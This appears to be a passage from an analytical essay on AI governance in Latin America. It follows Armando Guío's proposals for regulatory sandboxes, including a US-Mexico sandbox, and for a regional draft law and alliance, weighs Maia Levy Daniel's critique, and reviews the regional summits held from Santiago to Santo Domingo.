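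Governments can also combine sandboxes with binding rules. The OECD describes a staged approach in Thailand, which allows AI where existing rules permit it, plans sandboxes for particular sectors in the medium term, and leaves system-wide sandboxes for later. A country with few specialists could start with a sandbox in one sector that has a capable regulator, while its legislature bans uses it already knows to be harmful.

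### A sandbox across the US-Mexico border

Guío has since taken the idea to relations between the United States and Mexico. In February 2025, AI experts from both countries and elsewhere in Latin America met at Rice University to discuss the future of work. Rice University's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work* lists AI sandboxes to test governance models among the proposals, and Guío among the scholars leading the initiative. He then wrote a report on the symposium with Rodrigo Ferreira, Cristina Martínez Pinto and César Uribe. It covers regional collaboration in AI policymaking and draws on the participants' views, according to Ferreira's *New report on AI and The Future(s) of Work*. The sandbox proposal should therefore not be credited to Guío alone.

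The Baker Institute published Guío's own paper, *AI Sandboxes Are Shared Ground for US-Mexico Cooperation*, on 5 May 2026. He starts from the difficulty of governing AI "through static rules alone", because the technology changes quickly, crosses sectors and behaves differently from one context to another. He argues here that fixed rules are not enough, not that testing can replace binding rules.

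The two countries would bring different experience to a joint sandbox. In Texas, a state law, TRAIGA, puts the Department of Information Resources in charge of an AI sandbox. A council of lawmakers and members of the public also looks for existing regulations that hinder innovation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*. Mexico's sandbox proposal grew out of discussions that the British Embassy helped organise with UK government money. Mexico would first have to decide which authority runs the tests and under what rules.

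Joint sandboxes are easier to start in the EU, where member states share the AI Act, than between the United States and Mexico, which have no common AI statute. A waiver from Texas, for example, would not apply in Monterrey. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* recommends joint sandboxes among EU member states to save administrative resources, reduce fragmentation and discourage firms from shopping around for the most lenient regulator.

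Two governments could share evidence without adopting the same rules. If a manufacturer used the same hiring system in both countries, officials could agree on one set of tests for bias, compare the results and then each apply their own law. That would spare the firm a duplicate test and give the authority with fewer specialists access to the other's work. But each government would have to trust tests carried out partly by the other, and decide in advance what to do if a system passed in one country and failed in the other.

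## Adapting foreign laws and cooperating across the region

Three years before his paper on the United States and Mexico, Guío recommended that governments across Latin America share the results of regulatory tests, and he wanted the region to start drafting its own law. He and Elisabeth Sylvan of the Berkman Klein Center made these proposals in *Generative AI* (2023), an essay they wrote that May, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The essay addressed governments that were due to meet in Santiago, Chile, that October.

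### Between a ban and inaction

The essay responded to widespread fear about jobs. Unemployment in Latin America averaged about 7%, and the OECD had estimated that automation might replace more than a quarter of the region's jobs. Sylvan and Guío wanted governments to respond in proportion to the real risks. Banning innovation entirely would reduce the region's influence over how companies design and deploy AI tools. Inaction could deepen existing problems, weaken competitiveness and waste time.

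Rejecting those two extremes leaves most of the difficult choices open, such as whether police may use face recognition in public places. The essay allows for bans on particular uses but doesn't name any. Some groups in the region have since gone further. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a joint position of 30 civil society and academic organisations, calls for bans on AI systems incompatible with human rights, regardless of their purpose or who uses them.

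Sylvan and Guío recommended six measures:

1. Continue with existing AI policies and involve the public more.
2. Identify the public benefits of generative AI, such as faster replies from government agencies, and tell people about them.
3. Set limits on its use through ethical principles, incentives such as certification, and oversight.
4. Speed up regulatory experiments and write a first draft of AI legislation for the region.
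5. Teach AI skills, especially to women and children.
6. Form alliances with other countries instead of competing.

Sylvan and Guío wanted countries to test rules before enacting extensive regulation. The draft law is consistent with that if it is something to test, since policy prototyping starts from a draft rule. They wrote that the draft, which would cover generative AI, should support sandboxes and other prototyping. They did not say who would write it, whether one text would serve every country, or what test results would justify enacting it.

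Their AI alliance would bring governments and other organisations together around a shared agenda. Countries would exchange the results of their regulatory experiments, training programmes and public consultations, and could build shared data infrastructure to do so. This would help most where state capacity is low. Paraguay, for example, could study ANPD's test method before designing its own sandbox, and avoid some of the problems that delayed the Brazilian pilot.

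### Europe's process and American principles

Sylvan and Guío looked abroad for models but thought that legislation should suit the region's needs. They recommended following the European Commission's example of publishing a white paper that set out options for regulation and asked for comments. The Commission had published its white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the proposed Act was already available to copy when they wrote their essay.

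Many Latin American legislators adopted the content of the EU AI Act without a process comparable to the EU's. Levy Daniel (2025) found in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that the region's bills were often vague and lacked practical measures. Brazil's bill, which came out of three years of discussion with interested parties, was an exception.

Europe's process also depends on institutions that Latin America lacks. The Commission could turn its white paper into a proposal, which the European Parliament and member states could make binding across the EU. Pomares (2025), in *AI Governance in Latin America*, argues that the region cannot simply transplant the European approach without this "institutional density". She adds that Latin American countries mostly adopt AI and build applications, so rules for developers of the largest models are less relevant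 to them.

A regional draft could therefore only be a model for national legislatures. The nearest equivalent is the *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe*, a model AI law from Parlatino (the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament), a forum of national legislators. Parlatino has produced model laws on many subjects, so this one is weak evidence that the 2023 essay had any influence.

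For content, Sylvan and Guío looked to the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022 under President Joe Biden. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Sylvan and Guío suggested that Latin American countries might likewise put human rights ahead of technical questions, and procedure ahead of content. Such a law might require a welfare agency to explain a refusal and let a person review it, without specifying how accurate the agency's software must be.

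The Blueprint had no legal force, and Congress never turned it into law. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and the Blueprint was removed from the White House website, though it remains on the archived Biden version. Its principles may still be sound, but what happened to it shows the risk of relying on guidance from a president's office, as Colombia had already found with its algorithm register.

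### Levy Daniel's objections

Two months after the essay, Maia Levy Daniel questioned several of its recommendations in *AI Regulation in Latin America Requires a Thoughtful Process* (2023). Levy Daniel, a technology policy specialist affiliated with Argentina's Universidad de San Andrés, agreed that governments should respond in proportion to the risks but wanted a thorough study of each country first.

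She doubted the essay's premise that people in the region talked about generative AI mostly in negative terms. Judges in Colombia, Bolivia, Mexico and Peru had used ChatGPT in rulings and seemed keen to publicize this, and Costa Rican legislators had presented an AI bill written by ChatGPT. Neither side offered survey evidence, and both could be right, since the public may worry about a technology that officials like. Her examples still weaken the case for promoting the benefits, because a judge who already relies on a chatbot needs rules for checking its answers more than encouragement to use it.

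#### A region too varied for common advice

Levy Daniel objected more broadly to policymakers treating Latin America as a single unit. Its countries differ in their resources, progress on AI policy and respect for fundamental rights. She feared that general recommendations could justify more regulation without improving it, and could encourage authoritarian rules.

Later figures support her point about the differences between countries. According to Pomares, Brazil announced US$4 billion for a four-year AI strategy, while Colombia committed US$110 million over five years. Brazil's annual figure is about 45 times Colombia's, while its population is roughly four times as large. Uruguay scored 10 points, Colombia 8.5, Ecuador 4.5 and Venezuela 3 on a 2026 index of AI and democratic values that Globethics cites.

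Sylvan and Guío distinguished between countries that already had AI strategies and those still updating them, and they wanted rules to suit the region. But they gave the same six recommendations to governments with and without strong courts. Differences between countries are a good reason to reject a uniform law but a weaker reason to reject shared evidence, since Ecuador, for example, can learn from a Brazilian test without adopting Brazil's bill.

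#### Governments may copy repressive laws

The essay predicted that countries would learn from one another what works. Levy Daniel replied that governments also learn how to repress. Venezuela, El Salvador and Nicaragua had passed criminal laws that served to censor speech, and authoritarian governments elsewhere had borrowed problematic parts of NetzDG, Germany's law on online content.

The German example also shows a limit to her objection. Those governments did not need an alliance with Germany to copy its law, so avoiding cooperation would not have stopped them. The essay also gave governments a standard by telling them to test procedures that put international and regional human rights principles into effect. But it set no conditions for joining the alliance and offered no way to respond to a member that ignored those principles.

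In the following years, the main legal import was the EU's risk-based model. Levy Daniel has criticised that too. Her 2025 article cites the digital rights organisation Access Now, which considers the model incompatible with human rights because it lets companies put those rights at some risk if they meet certain requirements.

#### Vetting can become political control

Sylvan and Guío wrote that "AI tools need to be vetted" and suggested ethical certificates as an incentive for companies. Levy Daniel worried about relying on governments that people have little reason to trust for this vetting. She wanted human rights impact assessments so that vetting would not lend legitimacy to whatever a government chose to regulate.

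The danger depends on whether certification is mandatory. A company can sell its product without a voluntary certificate, but if the government requires one before anyone may use a chatbot, officials could withhold it because the chatbot answers questions about corruption. The essay does not specify whether vetting would be voluntary, although its emphasis on incentives suggests that it would be. It also supports a role for consumers and civil society, which would help only if those groups could challenge a decision.

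By 2025 Levy Daniel had found a related problem in actual bills, some of which gave the executive too much power to decide when and how the rules applied. The Globethics document proposes more specific safeguards than the essay did: independent audits, protection against reprisals, and a right for civil society and academics to request a review when serious risks exist.

### An alliance that outlasts governments

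Levy Daniel's last objection was to the alliance itself. She asked what problems it would address, whether governments would take part seriously, and whether it needed governments at all. New administrations in Latin America often abandon their predecessors' commitments, as had happened with Argentina's AI strategy. She suggested instead bringing together researchers and other experts who could advise governments when necessary. The academic network that Guío now directs is more like this group of experts than an alliance of states.

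National experience mostly supports her. According to Pomares, Mexico also completed an AI strategy shortly before a change of government and never put it into effect. Chile and Uruguay, however, kept their strategies after elections, with adjustments. Pomares notes that both had consulted widely and for a long time, and thinks this may have helped the strategies last. Two countries cannot prove the point, especially when both have relatively stable institutions, but they support the essay's advice to involve the public.

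Regional cooperation has lasted longer than Levy Daniel's objection might suggest. It began with the October 2023 meeting in Santiago that Sylvan and Guío had anticipated. UNESCO and CAF organised the meeting, and CAF also had Guío working on Brazil's sandbox proposal that year, so he was not a detached observer. The meeting produced the Santiago Declaration, which called for rules suited to the region, and a proposal for an intergovernmental AI council, according to IAPP's *AI regulation in Latin America*.

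A second summit, in Montevideo in 2024, brought together ministers, officials and experts from 20 countries. They approved another declaration and a roadmap of priorities for the next year. Separately, 17 countries adopted the Cartagena Declaration on responsible AI.

The third summit took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, with more than 20 countries represented. As SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), the delegates agreed on:

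- a roadmap for 2026–2027 that covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure;
- a permanent role for an existing working group, which will coordinate and monitor the roadmap;
- a regional group of specialists in AI and disinformation;
- practical projects, including an open course on AI skills and a playbook for disinformation incidents.

This is close to the alliance Sylvan and Guío proposed, and the course matches their advice on skills. Governments have kept attending even as several countries changed presidents. UNESCO and CAF probably helped, because they can organise the next meeting whoever wins an election. But participants at the Montevideo summit had promised to meet every year, and the third meeting came only in 2026. None of the projects SciDev.Net describes is a draft regional law.

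Governments also give up little by attending. Levy Daniel pointed out in 2025 that the earlier declarations had no mechanism to ensure compliance, and that Brazil favoured regulation while Argentina hoped to attract investors by avoiding it. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the most important measure would be how many countries turn their commitments into concrete policies. The working group could publish each country's progress on this.

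Neither Sylvan nor Guío appears to have published a reply to the 2023 critique. By February 2025, Levy Daniel had moved closer to their position. She called regional initiatives a crucial opportunity and suggested that they could support regional AI safety institutes, but still warned that new governments might abandon them. In May 2025, Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* proposed a regional governance network, warning that companies could otherwise exploit differences between national rules. Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi (2026), in *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, still found the region's debates fragmented for lack of a common strategy.

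### The claim that Latin America can lead

Guío made a more ambitious claim for the region in *Against the Odds*, a September 2025 essay for ReVista, Harvard's magazine on Latin America. After eight years in regional AI policymaking, he concluded that Latin American and Caribbean countries could lead on technology instead of only following others. He drew on his work with Colombia's president, reflected on the national AI strategy and how people received it, and considered what a more aggressive and adaptive regional agenda might look like.

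Colombia is a difficult example for this argument because it had early experience to share but lacked the continuity that the region would need to lead. Guío designed the country's first strategy, but Pomares reports that priorities and policies shifted when the government changed. The replacement policy came in early 2025, with the modest budget described above.

A lack of money also limits the claim, since Latin America receives only about 1.12% of global AI investment, according to Globethics, which cites the 2025 edition of a regional AI index. The 2026 edition ranks Chile, Brazil and Uruguay ahead of their neighbours but still reports gaps in computing power and investment. According to TeleSemana's *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026), most countries' strategies are underfunded, and their progress so far will not be enough to avoid technological dependence.

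Leadership is more plausible in fields that depend less on money. Pomares thinks regional coordination is the best way to address the lack of AI models in Spanish, a gap that Chile's national AI centre has begun to work on. Governments could also develop rules for countries that, like much of the world, mostly buy AI from abroad. The Santo Domingo agreement may do too little to support such efforts. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, welcomed its work on disinformation but told SciDev.Net that it omitted sovereignty, by which he meant using knowledge produced in and for the region.

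### Guío's position on binding law, 2020–2026

Guío does not appear to have commented in the Spanish-language press on the EU AI Act or on any Latin American bill. Evidence of his views on binding regulation has to come from broader texts, several of which he co-wrote.

| Date | Text | Authors | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Draft Ethical Framework | Guío | Start with ethics and gather evidence that might justify binding rules later |
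| 2021 | Paper on the Framework | Muñoz, Tamayo and Guío | Use soft law, but with firmer government action to regulate AI |
| May 2023 | Essay on generative AI | Sylvan and Guío | Test before enacting extensive rules, and start a regional draft law |
| October 2023 | Consultation on Brazil's sandbox | Guío and eight others | Use tests to inform new rules, not to eliminate regulation |
| September 2025 | ReVista essay | Guío | Consider a more aggressive and adaptive AI agenda |
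| May 2026 | Paper on US-Mexico sandboxes | Guío | AI is difficult to govern through fixed rules alone |

The clearest change came in May 2023, when Guío and Sylvan's essay described a first draft of legislation as a key next step. In 2020 Guío had treated legislation as a possible later stage. The two wanted drafting to begin while the tests were under way, but they were not asking legislatures to pass the draft immediately. Because they wrote the essay together, it is unclear which of them wanted the change.

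The number of new AI instruments in the region rose sharply that same year, but the essay does not give this as a reason. It was a response to generative AI and fears about the technology's effects. Its proposed order of work soon became harder to follow because legislators introduced hundreds of bills without waiting for sandbox results.

Other differences between the texts are mostly changes of emphasis. Guío's main instrument was a set of ethical principles in 2020 and the sandbox by 2026. Both suit a government that wants evidence before it imposes detailed duties, and neither rules out binding law. The "aggressive" agenda of 2025 could equally mean tougher regulation or faster investment, so it is not good evidence of a further shift.

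### Advice for the rest of the Global South

Guío's influence outside Latin America is harder to establish. The Berkman Klein Center profile credits his leadership with informing policies in Africa and Asia, among other regions, but names no specific policy. His places on ITU and UNICEF expert groups give him access to officials from many countries, but don't show that any government followed his advice. The comparison of sandboxes that cites him includes Rwanda, Mauritius and Thailand, but this shows only academic reach.

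Some of his advice could still apply there. A regulator in Kenya or Indonesia could test a narrow rule in one sector and publish the results, much as one in Colombia could. The regional draft law would be harder to reproduce. Sylvan and Guío wanted to build on regional human rights principles, and most Latin American countries share a human rights treaty and a court that interprets it. Asia has no equivalent court, so governments there would first have to agree which rights their shared rules should protect.
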